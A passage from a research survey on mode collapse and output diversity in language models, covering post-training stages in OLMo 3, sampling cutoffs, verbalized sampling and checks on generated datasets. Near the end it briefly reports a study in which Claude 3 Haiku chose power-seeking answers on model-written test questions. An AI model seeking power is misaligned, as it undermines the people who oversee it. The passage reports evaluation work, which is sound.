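*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes collapse to the goal of maximising expected reward. On this account, the penalty only counteracts the pressure to collapse, and developers have to tune it carefully. However, all of these formulas describe the end point of perfect training, and developers stop long before that, so only comparisons of real models can show how far the narrowing goes in practice.

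### Following one model through its training

Early comparisons found that the effect depends on the task. Skobelev and colleagues report that Kirk and colleagues (2024) found RLHF made summaries less varied, both for the same prompt and across different prompts, but did not meaningfully change variety when models followed general instructions.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 through three lines of post-training that begin with the same base model:

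- Think writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its developers fine-tuned it on about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, then applied preference training and reinforcement learning.
- Instruct answers directly. Its developers took the fine-tuned Think model, trained it on about 2.2 million further examples from a wider range of sources, and then applied the same two later stages with partly different data.
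- RL-Zero skips the first two stages. Its developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

The researchers collected 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and contested questions. They removed the written reasoning and measured semantic diversity as the average distance between the embeddings of the final answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

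| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Instruct's 38% loss at fine-tuning is a net figure. Its developers began with a model that had already lost 62%, so the second round of fine-tuning restored 24 percentage points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this recovery to the wider range of sources in the second round's examples, and conclude that developers who care about variety should not take their examples from just one or two models. Their explanation is plausible, but the second set of examples also differed in other ways, such as leaving out the reasoning, and no run changed only the number of sources.

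How much diversity a training stage removes also depends on how much the earlier stages left. Preference training lowered Instruct's diversity by 23 points and Think's by only 4, probably because Think had little left to lose. Both lines finished with roughly a third of the base model's diversity. A measurement of how much diversity preference training removes therefore applies to a particular sequence of training stages, not to the method in general.

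RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's diversity even though its developers used no penalty. This does not necessarily contradict the theory, because training evidently stopped far from the point that the formulas describe. RL-Zero's versions answered 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think, and a model judge preferred its stories to the base model's only half the time. Diversity also depended on the kind of reward. Versions rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, and versions rewarded for writing working programs kept 88%.

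Most of the diversity lost was in meaning. A measure of word variety, which resembles distinct-n but corrects for length, held steady or rose as semantic diversity fell. For Think's stories, word variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the Vendi Score, which estimates the effective number of different stories, fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. A researcher who checked only the wording would conclude that training made the stories more varied. The stories did improve in another respect, since the judge preferred them to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

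Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering was making the Think models' answers similar. When they made the models answer immediately, diversity hardly changed, though stories became slightly more varied. Accuracy fell by 8 to 32 points on the tasks with checkable answers. The models had not been trained to answer this way, so the test can't rule out every effect of the format, but switching off the reasoning clearly doesn't restore diversity.

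### Losing wrong answers and losing right ones

Some of this lost variety was worthless because it came from wrong answers. To separate the removal of mistakes from narrowing among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, both among all answers and among only the correct ones.

Karouzos and colleagues divide the drop in average distance among correct answers by the drop among all answers. They count the resulting share as genuine narrowing and attribute the rest to the removal of errors. For example, if training reduces the average distance from 0.30 to 0.10 among all answers and from 0.20 to 0.08 among correct ones, the genuine share is 0.12 out of 0.20, or 60%. The genuine share was 83% for instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit, and 57% to 64% for mathematics. On the two programming benchmarks, it was 38% for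 MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval.

The low figures for programming may be partly an artefact, because an embedding trained on prose can miss differences between programs. When the researchers compared the structure of correct programs, the average distance between solutions was 0.53 for the Think model on HumanEval and 0.89 for the base model and RL-Zero on MBPP. Because these are different benchmarks, the size of the gap is uncertain. The method also needs at least two correct answers out of 16 for each problem, which a weak base model will mostly achieve on easier problems.

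Stories and opinions cannot be divided into correct and incorrect, so the split cannot show how much of their lost variety was worth keeping. On a set of prompts about contested values, Think lost 78% of the base model's diversity. Some of the lost answers may have been confused or off-topic, and others may have expressed views that real people hold.

Narrowing among correct answers has a practical drawback even in mathematics. A common way to improve accuracy is to take the most frequent of several answers. With 16 answers to each school mathematics problem, this raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, partly because Think was already right 93% of the time. On questions designed around popular misconceptions, taking the most frequent answer made every model less accurate, so agreement among repeated answers is weak evidence that they are right.

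### Does fine-tuning create the defaults?

If a model loses much of its diversity during supervised fine-tuning, it may have learned its default answers from the examples, or the base model may already have had them and fine-tuning brought them out. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) tested these possibilities with metaphors for time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope.

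They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about other subjects. None of the 30 used the comparisons under study. When they asked the model for 100 metaphors on each topic, it strongly or moderately preferred one comparison for four of the five topics. The exception was hope, which had no clear favourite. The examples taught the model the form of an answer, but its preferences must have come from somewhere else.

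Next they added one example metaphor for each topic and repeated the training:

- When the example used the model's existing favourite, that comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of the answers.
- When it used the sixth most common comparison, the share was only 1% to 12%.
- When it compared the topic to food, as in "Time is a sandwich", the food never caught on. The model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

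Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a default but not introduce one. Their experiment better supports a weaker conclusion, that a new default needs more repetition than an existing one, because the implausible metaphor did become a default when they repeated it five to seven times in a follow-up. Commercial developers train on far more examples than the experiment used and could easily repeat an odd phrase that often. The weaker conclusion could help explain how lighthouses came to fill OLMo's stories when they were rare in its training examples.

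The base models also gave a narrow range of answers when the prompt included words typical of an assistant. Given the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the Llama base model produced a wide range of comparisons. With "Sure! Happy to help." added in front, it compared time to a river in 87% of its answers. With the same addition, the OLMo 3 base model compared time to a thief in 85% of its answers, and Qwen3 did so in 76%. A base model can continue a poem, a forum post or a textbook, and much of its variety arises because the prompt leaves open which kind of text it is. A few words in an assistant's voice settle that, and post-training may do something similar for every prompt.

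This complicates comparisons that treat the base model's variety as the natural level. Post-training is still a problem for researchers who use an assistant, because they get the narrow answers either way. Fortier and colleagues also tested later training stages of OLMo 3 and a second family of open models, Tülu 3, on the 100 Infinity-Chat prompts. Answers were already similar after fine-tuning, and preference training and reinforcement learning made them only modestly more so. Average similarities were mostly above 0.7, but Schaeffer and his co-authors found similarities close to that between answers with different ideas, so the small change between stages is more informative than the level.

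### Are base models narrower than their training data?

If defaults exist before post-training, pretraining itself might make a model less varied than the text it learned from. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) compared three model families, OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, with their training data, which is public.

A corpus rarely contains many continuations of the same passage, so they could not measure the spread for each prompt separately. Instead, they collected pairs of short openings and their continuations, and calculated the Vendi Score for the pairs and for the openings alone. Dividing the first score by the second gives an effective number of continuations, adjusted for the variety of the openings. They then replaced the real continuations with the model's.

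With 20,000 pairs and openings of three to five tokens, the training data had an effective number of 339. OLMo's was 297, or 12% lower, when it sampled from its unmodified probabilities. It fell to 287 with top-p sampling and to 219 when OLMo always chose the most likely token. With unmodified sampling, Pythia and GPT-Neo were each about 8% below their training data.

The gap depended heavily on the length of the opening given to the model. For 16-token continuations, OLMo was 5% below the data after eight-token openings, but only 1.5% below after 32-token openings. The gap generally grew as the researchers added more pairs, so these percentages are not fixed properties of the model. Even the largest is small compared with the losses that Karouzos and colleagues found in post-training, although the two studies used different measures.

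*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) also tested for narrowing and found none overall. At the end of pretraining, the average entropy of OLMo 2 and Pythia models equaled their cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the average of $-\ln p$ for the tokens that actually came next in the text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave them. Entropy is the same average for tokens drawn from the model's own probabilities. An overconfident model has an entropy below its cross-entropy, so equality means the models were neither too confident nor too unsure on average.

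The two findings can both be true. An average can hide predictions that are too narrow in some places and too broad in others. The second test also always gave the model real text to continue, while in Wu and Farnia's test the model continued from its own earlier tokens, where small errors can build up. The results suggest that pretraining causes little narrowing in ordinary text, and perhaps more when the model has very little context.

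### Too few examples can narrow or widen the answers

Fine-tuning on a sample of human answers should in principle teach a model how varied those answers are. Skobelev and colleagues studied what happens when the sample is small. Imagine fitting a model many times, each time to a new sample from the same target distribution. Let $p_i$ be the target probability of answer $i$, $q_i$ the fitted probability, and $b_i$ the average error, which is the mean of $q_i$ over all the fits minus $p_i$. The expected gap between the model's collision probability and the target's is

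$$\mathbb{E}[C(q)] - C(p) = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(q_i) + \sum_i b_i^2 + 2\sum_i p_i b_i .$$

The first two terms can only make the model too narrow. Suppose the target is a fair coin, and half the fits give heads a probability of 0.7 while the other half give it 0.3. The fits are right on average, so every $b_i$ is zero. But each fit has a collision probability of 0.58 instead of 0.50, because an error in either direction makes one side of the coin more likely than the other.

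The last term can be positive or negative. Suppose the target is 80% yes and 20% no, and every fit gives 60% yes and 40% no. The variance is zero, the squared errors add 0.08, and the last term is 2(0.8 × −0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2), or −0.24. The model's collision probability is then 0.16 below the target's 0.68, so the model is over-dispersed. Small samples therefore do not inherently push a model towards mode collapse, because the outcome depends on where the model started and what it was learning.

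Skobelev and colleagues checked this by training 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew. Models that started from random settings were too varied with the smallest samples and too narrow with most of the larger ones.

More data can close the gap because of the square-root bound given earlier with the collision ratio:

$$|C(p)-C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)} .$$

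In the proof, a collision is an event involving a pair of answers, so its probability can differ between model and target by at most the total variation distance between their distributions of pairs. By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between the pair distributions. This divergence is twice the divergence for single answers, so the collision probabilities differ by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$. Supervised fine-tuning works by reducing $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, so it also tightens this bound.

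For long texts, the limit can be too loose to help. The divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token, so an average of 0.01 per token over 100 tokens adds up to 1. The limit then allows a gap of 1, which is the largest possible. It is useful for a survey answer that consists of one choice, but Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge that it is not meaningful for their programs.

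Their experiments with real data used two Gemma and two Qwen models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. For the survey test, each model received a question and a description of a demographic group, such as people of a certain age, sex and region. The researchers compared the model's probabilities with the answers that real people in that group gave in three surveys. Before fine-tuning, three models had median collision ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. The smaller Qwen model's median ratios were already close to 1, at 0.99 to 1.10.

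A little training data made that fourth model worse. Its median ratio on the General Social Survey rose to 2.22 before coming back down, so a researcher who fine-tunes on a few hundred answers could cause the problem they were trying to fix. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four models had median ratios within 10% of 1 on every survey. Their answers also came closer to the human ones, as the median total variation distance fell from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11.

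For people whose answers the researchers had kept out of training, the median ratios were 1.01 to 1.08, which means the range of answers was still very slightly narrow. The training data included other people's answers to the same questions, so the test gives little evidence about new questions. However, Skobelev and colleagues cite work by Xie and colleagues in which fine-tuning one model on 1,000 records improved its overall realism on surveys that were not used in the fine-tuning.

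In the programming test, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 before fine-tuning. Judged by code structure, both Gemma models were too narrow and both Qwen models too varied. Fine-tuning on more human solutions moved all four ratios towards 1. But the human programs had all passed the problem's tests, while the generated ones only had to parse as Python. Some of the Qwen models' extra variety may therefore have come from programs that did not work, and fine-tuning may have reduced it by removing errors.

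### Data, method and sample size

Small samples of human answers are the least likely explanation for why ordinary assistants give a narrow range of answers. Developers never set out to teach these models how Americans answer the General Social Survey, so a poor match before fine-tuning is not the result of training on too few survey answers. The experiments by Skobelev and colleagues show that enough human data can restore the spread, but they don't show what caused the narrowing. Sample size becomes the main concern when a researcher fine-tunes a model on a limited set of human answers.

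More data also helps only if the training has the right target. For supervised fine-tuning on human answers, the target is the human distribution, and the error can shrink towards zero with more data. For preference training and reinforcement learning, the target is $\pi^*$, which may be narrower than anything people would produce. If raters prefer familiar text, collecting more of their ratings would help developers match that narrow target more closely.

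The evidence that training data narrows the range of answers is strong but indirect. The Think model lost most of its variety when it learned from two models, and a wider set of sources restored some of it. In the metaphor experiment, one extra example was enough to make an already common answer more common. The evidence that the training method also matters is clearest in small cases, such as choosing between 1 and 2. The RL-Zero result suggests that reinforcement learning does not always have a large effect.

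The effects of data and method also can't be fully separated, because the power in the sharpening formula is $1+\alpha/\beta$, where $\alpha$ is the raters' bias and $\beta$ is the penalty chosen by the developers. Doubling the bias therefore has the same effect on the power as halving the penalty. To measure the two contributions, developers would have to train the same base model repeatedly, changing only the examples in some runs and only the penalty in others. The OLMo comparisons come closest to this, but the model lines they compare differ in several respects.

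## Changing the prompt or the sampling settings to find missing answers

Suppose a researcher asks a model 200 times for a random US state and never gets Wyoming. The model may give Wyoming a probability of one in a thousand, in which case it would be missing from 200 replies about 82% of the time. The probability may also be too low for Wyoming to appear in any sample of practical size, or the model may never have learned that Wyoming is a state. Changing the request helps to separate these cases. If Wyoming appears when the researcher asks for a list of all the states, the model can produce it, and the original request favoured other answers. If Wyoming is still missing, the model either never learned that it is a state or gives it too low a probability for it to appear in practice. The new request must not contain the answer, because a model told to compare time to a sandwich will do so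 even if it would almost never make that comparison otherwise.

### Validity and diversity

Sampling settings are the easiest thing to change. To analyse what they can recover, Banayeeanzade and colleagues define two quantities:

$$\text{Validity} = \sum_{y\in V} p(y), \qquad \text{Diversity} = \frac{e^{H(\tilde p)}}{|V|}.$$

Here $V$ is the set of valid answers, $p$ is the model's output distribution, and $\tilde p$ is $p$ restricted to $V$ and rescaled. Diversity is therefore the effective number of valid answers the model gives, divided by the number that exist. A model that names five of the fifty states equally often, and nothing else, has a validity of 1 and a diversity of 0.1.

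Raising the temperature increases diversity but can make many more answers invalid. Suppose a question has ten valid one-token answers. The model gives its default answer a probability of 0.90 and each of the other nine 0.01. It spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over 1,000 invalid tokens.

| Temperature | Default | Nine other valid answers | Invalid answers | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.17 |
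| 1.5 | 51% | 23% | 26% | 0.37 |
| 2 | 19% | 18% | 63% | 0.58 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 adds 9 percentage points to the share of other valid answers and 62 to the share of invalid ones. The invalid share grows so much because there are a thousand invalid tokens, although each is still much rarer than any valid answer. The valid answers the researcher wanted are slightly less common at 2 than at 1.5.

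In this example, top-k sampling with $k$ set to 10 would remove every invalid token, and the researcher could then raise the temperature safely. This works because every valid token ranks above every invalid one, a property that Banayeeanzade and colleagues call order calibration. The example lacks shape calibration, the property that each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers it can lead to.

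### Valid tokens mixed with invalid ones

The model's ranking of tokens is often wrong in longer texts too. Banayeeanzade and colleagues had a Qwen3.5 model write very short stories beginning with "In". They forced it to continue with different tokens from its ranked list, then let it finish each story with the most likely tokens. A model judge scored the stories out of 10.

| Rank of the forced token | How the story began | Score |
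|---|---|---|
| 1 | In 2045 | 10 |
| 201 | In Obsidian City | 10 |
| 208 | Ineeded to write a story | 7 |
| 507 | Inebriated by the scent of rain | 10 |
| 23,606 | In gone, the clock struck thirteen | 7 |
| 42,273 | In cartoons, the sky is always blue | 10 |

Any cutoff strict enough to exclude "Ineeded" also excludes "Inebriated" and the story about cartoons. Larger models were only slightly better at ranking valid tokens first. The judge's verdicts are approximate, since they matched human labels for 81 of 100 texts.

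To test whether the excluded tokens lead to different stories, the researchers spent two steps sampling only from tokens labelled valid, then let the model continue normally. The average embedding distance between the texts was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for top-k, 0.29 for min-p and 0.25 for top-p, each at its best setting with validity of at least 0.8. The reported spread around these averages was 0.12 to 0.15, so the advantage over top-k is uncertain.

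### Why small losses compound

Losses multiply over the length of a text. Suppose a story has 20 points where it could continue in several ways. For 90% of complete stories to be valid, about 99.5% of the choices at each point must be valid. If a cutoff that strict also removes a fifth of the valid continuations at each point, only $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%, of the valid stories remain possible. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove more generally that the share of valid texts a cutoff leaves possible shrinks exponentially with the number of such points.

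Poor shape has the same effect even when the order is perfect. Suppose every step has two valid tokens, ranked first and second, and each token is $q$ times as likely as the one above it. The invalid tokens then together have a probability of about $q^2$. A validity of 99% per step requires $q$ to be 0.1, so the two valid tokens have shares of 91% and 9%, an effective number of 1.36 instead of 2. After ten steps there are 1,024 valid texts but an effective number of only 21, a diversity of 2%. Raising the temperature increases $q$, which evens out the valid tokens but also makes invalid ones more likely. Real distributions follow this pattern only roughly, because they fall steeply at first and then have a long, flatter tail.

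### US states and random digits

Banayeeanzade and colleagues could calculate validity and diversity exactly for short answers. They used the prompt "Randomly name a US state with no additional explanation" and computed each state's probability at many temperatures. A few states were far more likely than the rest. Raising the temperature moved much of the probability to invalid answers before the states became equally likely.

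They then tried a cutoff that used the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which tokens those were. Ordinary methods don't have this information. With this cutoff and a suitable temperature, Llama 3.1 reached full validity and full diversity. The model had therefore ranked the states correctly, and it had learned the rare ones but given them low probability. Top-k, top-p and min-p fell short because none of them puts the cutoff in the right place at every step.

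In a second test, OLMo 3 produced sequences of two to four random digits, all of which should be equally likely. The trade-off between validity and diversity worsened as the sequences got longer, and worsened further when the digits had to satisfy a condition on their sum. The evidence on the special cutoff is less consistent in this test. According to the main discussion, it did not readily achieve high diversity even without the condition, but according to an appendix covering four model families, it often came close to the ideal without the condition and fell short only with it.

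These results apply to methods that cut off a ranked list of tokens. Changing the prompt produces a different ranking, so it might recover answers that changing the cutoff cannot.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

The best-known prompt for this purpose is verbalized sampling, from Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who also proposed that raters' preference for typical text causes mode collapse. Their example of the problem is a request for a joke about coffee, to which Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all replied with the same joke. The method works as follows:

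1. The researcher asks for several responses in one reply, such as five 100-word stories about a bear.
2. The prompt tells the model to give a probability for each response and to sample the responses at random from the full distribution.
3. The model writes the stories with a number beside each one.
4. The researcher keeps them all or picks one, and starts a new conversation if more are needed.

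The Decoder's *Verbalized sampling is a simple prompt technique* describes two variations of the technique, one in which the model reasons step by step first and one that collects the responses over several turns. Zhang and colleagues found that verbalized sampling increased diversity in creative writing 1.6- to 2.1-fold over direct prompting, without reducing safety or factual accuracy, and that more capable models benefited more.

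The probabilities are text the model writes, not a readout of its output distribution, so a researcher can't use them as measurements. The comparison with direct prompting also changes two things at once, because the model gives several answers and attaches probabilities to them.

### Is a plain list just as good?

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, separated the two changes by comparing lists with and without probabilities. They scored each set by diversity coverage, which is the total quality of its distinct answers divided by the highest total possible for a set of that size. For questions with a fixed list of correct answers, this is the share of those answers that the model found. The table gives the coverage for 50 answers. For the plain list, they asked the model for every answer it could think of. For the tagged list, they asked for each answer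 in a separate tag, as in the original version of verbalized sampling.

| Questions and model | Plain list | Plain list with probabilities | Tagged list | Tagged list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers, Llama 8B | 88.6% | 89.8% | 72.0% | 79.2% |
| Fixed answers, GPT-4o | 89.8% | 84.3% | 68.1% | 68.6% |
| Open-ended, Llama 8B | 10.0% | 9.2% | 8.9% | 9.1% |
| Open-ended, GPT-4o | 11.0% | 8.7% | 7.3% | 7.3% |

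Adding probabilities to a plain list lowered coverage in three of the four rows. Adding them to a tagged list helped Llama on fixed answers and otherwise made almost no difference. The plain list beat the version closest to the original method in every row. These results are consistent with the 1.6- to 2.1-fold gain, which was measured against asking for one answer at a time, but they suggest that much of that gain comes from asking for a list. The comparison includes only two models, and the original result used a measure other than coverage.

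Both models could produce nearly all of the fixed answers. With up to 1,000 answers per question, the plain list covered 96.5% of them for Llama and 94.1% for GPT-4o.

Asking a model for lists lowers the quality of its answers. Liu and colleagues collected 50 answers to each of a set of real user prompts. For a model chosen at random from 18, about 14 of the 50 answers were distinct when each reply contained one answer, compared with about 28 when the model wrote lists. With lists, the average quality score from a reward model fell from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 10. Answers further down a list tended to be worse, and on another set of prompts the listed answers were also much shorter.

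Asking for a list works because the model can avoid what it has already written, but this advantage can disappear. *Ladders in Chaos* (2026) compared translations from separate requests with translations written one after another, where the model could see the earlier ones. The first two sequential translations were almost never exact duplicates, compared with a duplicate rate of about 0.9 for separate requests. But in later rounds, sequential translation produced repeats more often than separate requests did.

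Researchers can also specify how the outputs should differ. For *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of email agents, asking a model to reword a message one version at a time kept producing the same stock opening. The researchers then asked for six versions at a time, each with a different assigned framing, and favoured the version whose opening they had used least.

Stronger models do not always benefit more from verbalized sampling. In *PopGen* (2026), which generates varied behaviours for simulated agents, switching to a stronger model raised the quality of multi-turn verbalized sampling by 1.00 point but lowered its diversity by 0.06. A version that generated extra candidates and selected among them in a separate step improved on both measures.

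### A random string as a seed

*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) keeps one answer per request but uses a prompt that tells the model to write a random string and use it to choose the answer. For example, the characters in "k7Q" have the ASCII codes 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. To flip a coin with a 30% chance of heads, the model can divide this sum by 10 and answer heads if the remainder is 0, 1 or 2. Here the remainder is 3, so the answer is tails. The characters don't have to be perfectly random, because adding many of them evens out moderate biases.

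GPT-4o's error on this coin, measured as Jensen–Shannon divergence, fell from 0.117 to 0.010. Answering tails every time would give an error of 0.117. DeepSeek-R1's error fell from 0.070 to 0.0015, about as low as an ordinary random-number generator's. Misaki and Akiba warn that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters may make mistakes in the calculation.

Open-ended requests have no options to number, so the model has to invent them. DeepSeek-R1 usually wrote a list of possible answers and used the string to pick one. For creative tasks, it more often wrote a template and used parts of the string to fill in separate details. On the main *NoveltyBench* prompts, the average number of distinct answers in eight attempts rose from 4.7 to 6.2.

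Raising the temperature for the ordinary prompt from 0.6 to 1.0 was an easier way to get part of that gain, and it gave 5.6 distinct answers. The higher temperature scored slightly better than the string method on the benchmark's measure of useful variety, at 6.03 compared with 5.92. For creative prompts alone, the string method did better on both measures.

### Removing the chat format

Chat software wraps each request in a template that marks where the user's message ends and the assistant's begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five post-trained models the same instructions with and without this template. Diversity was higher without it in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. For one set of short stories, the average embedding distance between Llama 3's continuations was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. Plain-text labels such as "user" and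 "assistant" also reduced diversity, but less than the full template. Fortier and colleagues similarly found that a few words in an assistant's voice can narrow a base model's metaphors.

Keeping the template and asking for creativity was an unreliable substitute for removing the template. In a test with a small Llama model, it raised the distance between those stories only from 0.20 to 0.23, compared with 0.38 without the template. The entropy of travel recommendations rose from 2.10 to 3.51, higher than without the template, but the entropy of book recommendations fell from 2.15 to 0.95. A prompt meant to increase variety can reduce it, so researchers have to measure its effect on their own task.

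Raising the temperature also added less variety when the template was present. But in a separate test of general questions, a reward model gave higher scores to answers written with the template, so some of the variety gained by removing it may come from worse answers. Removing the template requires a model that accepts raw text, since commercial chat services add the template themselves.

### Can prompting repair the loss?

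Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning without further training. But the studies of verbalized sampling and random strings report large gains from prompting alone. Karouzos and colleagues based their conclusion on an experiment that switched off the model's written reasoning, which is different from asking for several answers. Their result shows that one change at inference time fails, but it doesn't rule out others.

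They have a stronger case if repair means restoring everything that post-training removed. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) replaced some layers of post-trained models with the corresponding layers from the base models, then gave the original and altered models the same verbalized sampling prompt. In all three model families, the altered models gave the most diverse answers to open-ended questions while keeping a high share of them correct. Prompting alone had therefore not recovered all of the available variety. Prompting also doesn't change the weights, so anyone who later sends the ordinary request will get the same default as before.

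The apparent size of a gain depends on the measure. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model had the highest coverage (23.8%, against 21.1% for GPT-5.4). It gave about 43 distinct answers out of 50 with an average quality of 3.0, while GPT-5.4 gave 27 with an average quality of 4.7. The small model might suit a researcher looking for unusual possibilities, but probably not one who needs usable test items. The rewordings that Schaeffer and colleagues tested also had a clearer effect on embeddings than on the number of ideas.

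The results also depend on the task. Asking for a list can recover nearly all the US states because the set is small and the model has learned it. On open-ended prompts, Liu and colleagues were still finding new answers after 200 attempts, so a missing answer there is much weaker evidence that the model cannot produce it. Comparisons between methods are fairest when their validity is equal, so Banayeeanzade and colleagues required a validity of at least 0.8 from every sampling method before comparing diversity.

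### A request for variety has its own distribution

Adding "give me an unusual answer" to a prompt shows what else the model can produce, but the answer frequencies no longer measure its response to the original question. Suppose that 70% of people in a town travel to work by car, 20% by bus and 10% by bicycle. A model prompted to answer as residents gives car 95% of the time, bus 4% and bicycle 1%. Its collision ratio is 1.7, so its answers are too narrow. When the researcher asks for varied answers, the model gives each option a third of the time, and the ratio falls to 0.6. All three options are now common, but there are more than three times as many cyclists as there should be.

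Misaki and Akiba's experiments show how a test can miss this problem. As a comparison method, they used 50 paraphrases of each prompt and shuffled the order of the options. This worked well when every option was supposed to be equally likely, but less well when one option was supposed to be much more common than the others. A method that spreads answers evenly will do well on tasks like rolling dice or picking a random state, where an even spread is correct, but it can still misrepresent a population.

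A list doesn't show how common each answer is. A complete list of US states contains California and Wyoming once each, although California has more than sixty times as many people. The list is good evidence that the model can name Wyoming, but the researcher needs another source to decide how often Wyoming should appear.

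## Checking a generated dataset before using it in research

Researchers usually check generated test questions, scenarios or training examples one at a time. This catches wrong answers and confusing wording but not a lack of variety, because 1,000 copies of one excellent question would still have an excellent average score.

Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *SynAE* with 225 conversations in which people ask an assistant about tourist attractions. They built synthetic sets in which copies of a single conversation made up 10% to 90% of the items. As the number of copies rose, nearly all the synthetic items still closely resembled a real one, but far fewer of the real answers had a close match in the synthetic set.

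Choosing a model by the quality of its individual outputs can favour one whose outputs vary little. *YourBench* (2025) compared how well models write test questions. OpenAI's o3-mini consistently wrote clear, answerable questions but with little variety, while Qwen2.5 32B wrote more varied questions that were slightly less valid on average.

### When generated tests change the result

An early example is a dataset of 24,500 multiple-choice questions that Perez and colleagues published in 2022 to test models for tendencies such as seeking power. People wrote about a third of the questions and models wrote the rest. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* found that Claude 3 Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions in that category and 88% of the model-written ones. Across the dataset, a model judge rated the model-written questions higher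 than the human-written ones (8.1 compared with 7.2 out of 10), although some questions appeared more than ten times.

Repetition may not have caused the gap, because the audit also found inverted answer keys in the power-seeking category. If the inverted keys affected only one of the two sets, correcting them would shrink the gap from 63 percentage points to 13.

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests. For the test on negation, language researchers judged 65% of the generated questions valid, compared with 58% of the human-written ones. Yet models ranked differently on the two versions. GPT-4o had the lowest accuracy of five models on the human-written version (70%) and the highest on the generated one (84%). The generated questions were generally easier, but Gill and colleagues did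 not measure their diversity, so low variety is only one possible explanation.

A generated dataset can also be good enough for one comparison and misleading for another. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) tested systems that search a collection of documents and then write an answer. Generated and human questions gave largely the same ranking of search settings, but often different rankings of the language models that wrote the answers. The researchers suspect that the mismatch comes from differences in the type of question and a bias towards certain writing styles.

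The most direct evidence that variety matters comes from *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (Yadav, 2026). Yadav introduced seven faults into an airline customer-service agent and looked for a drop in its test results. A set of 30 routine scenarios detected none of the faults. Yadav also drew 20 mixed sets of the same size that included harder cases, and these produced six detections out of a possible 140. Five of the six were for a fault that made the agent transfer every customer to a human, so variety helped with one fault, but only in a quarter of the mixed sets. The mixed sets also tested a different selection of the airline's rules, which could explain part of the difference.

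### The procedure

A researcher can check a generated dataset in eight steps, preferably on a pilot batch before paying for the full set:

1. State the population that the data should represent.
2. List the attributes that matter and the values each can take.
3. Send every prompt repeatedly and in several wordings.
4. Remove invalid items.
5. Count near-duplicates.
6. Compare the share of each attribute value with an outside source.
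7. Repeat the measurements with a second metric and a second generating model.
8. Read a random sample.

### Choosing the population and its attributes

"Harmful requests" is too vague to define a population. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, sorted the prompts of five safety benchmarks into six categories of harm and found that the proportions differed greatly between benchmarks. One benchmark concentrated on privacy and another on self-harm, so a model could look safe on one and unsafe on the other even if neither benchmark contained an error.

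The researcher also has to decide whether the set should match how often cases occur in practice or cover every important case. Suppose 5% of the messages to a medical chatbot describe an emergency. A set of 1,000 with the same proportion would contain only 50 emergencies, so a researcher might make half the set emergencies and reweight the results later. If the chatbot fails in 10% of emergencies and 2% of other cases, its failure rate on this set is 6%, but its rate on actual messages is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 2%, or 2.4%.

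For the chatbot, the attributes might include the medical problem, its urgency, the patient's age and how clearly the patient writes. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents handle several users' private information, lists every combination of attribute values and removes the impossible ones. It then checks that each attribute changes the correct decision in at least one case. With more attributes, there are soon too many combinations to cover, but a dataset can still cover every pair of values. Six attributes with five values each have 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs of values from different attributes. Each scenario contains 15 of those pairs, so 1,000 scenarios could include every pair about 40 times.

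Writing attribute values into the prompts makes the output more varied. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) assigns each item a random selection of values. In *Privasis* (2026), which generates fictional private records, diversity of meaning fell sharply when the prompts no longer specified the type and format of the record.

By contrast, Singh, Djurisic and colleagues (2026) found in *Invent a Dataset* that fixed requirements, such as a particular tone or output format, reduced diversity by 15% to 22% in all five leading models they tested. The effects probably differ because the values in *Privasis* change from record to record, whereas a fixed requirement pushes every item in the same direction.

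### Repeating and rewording the prompts

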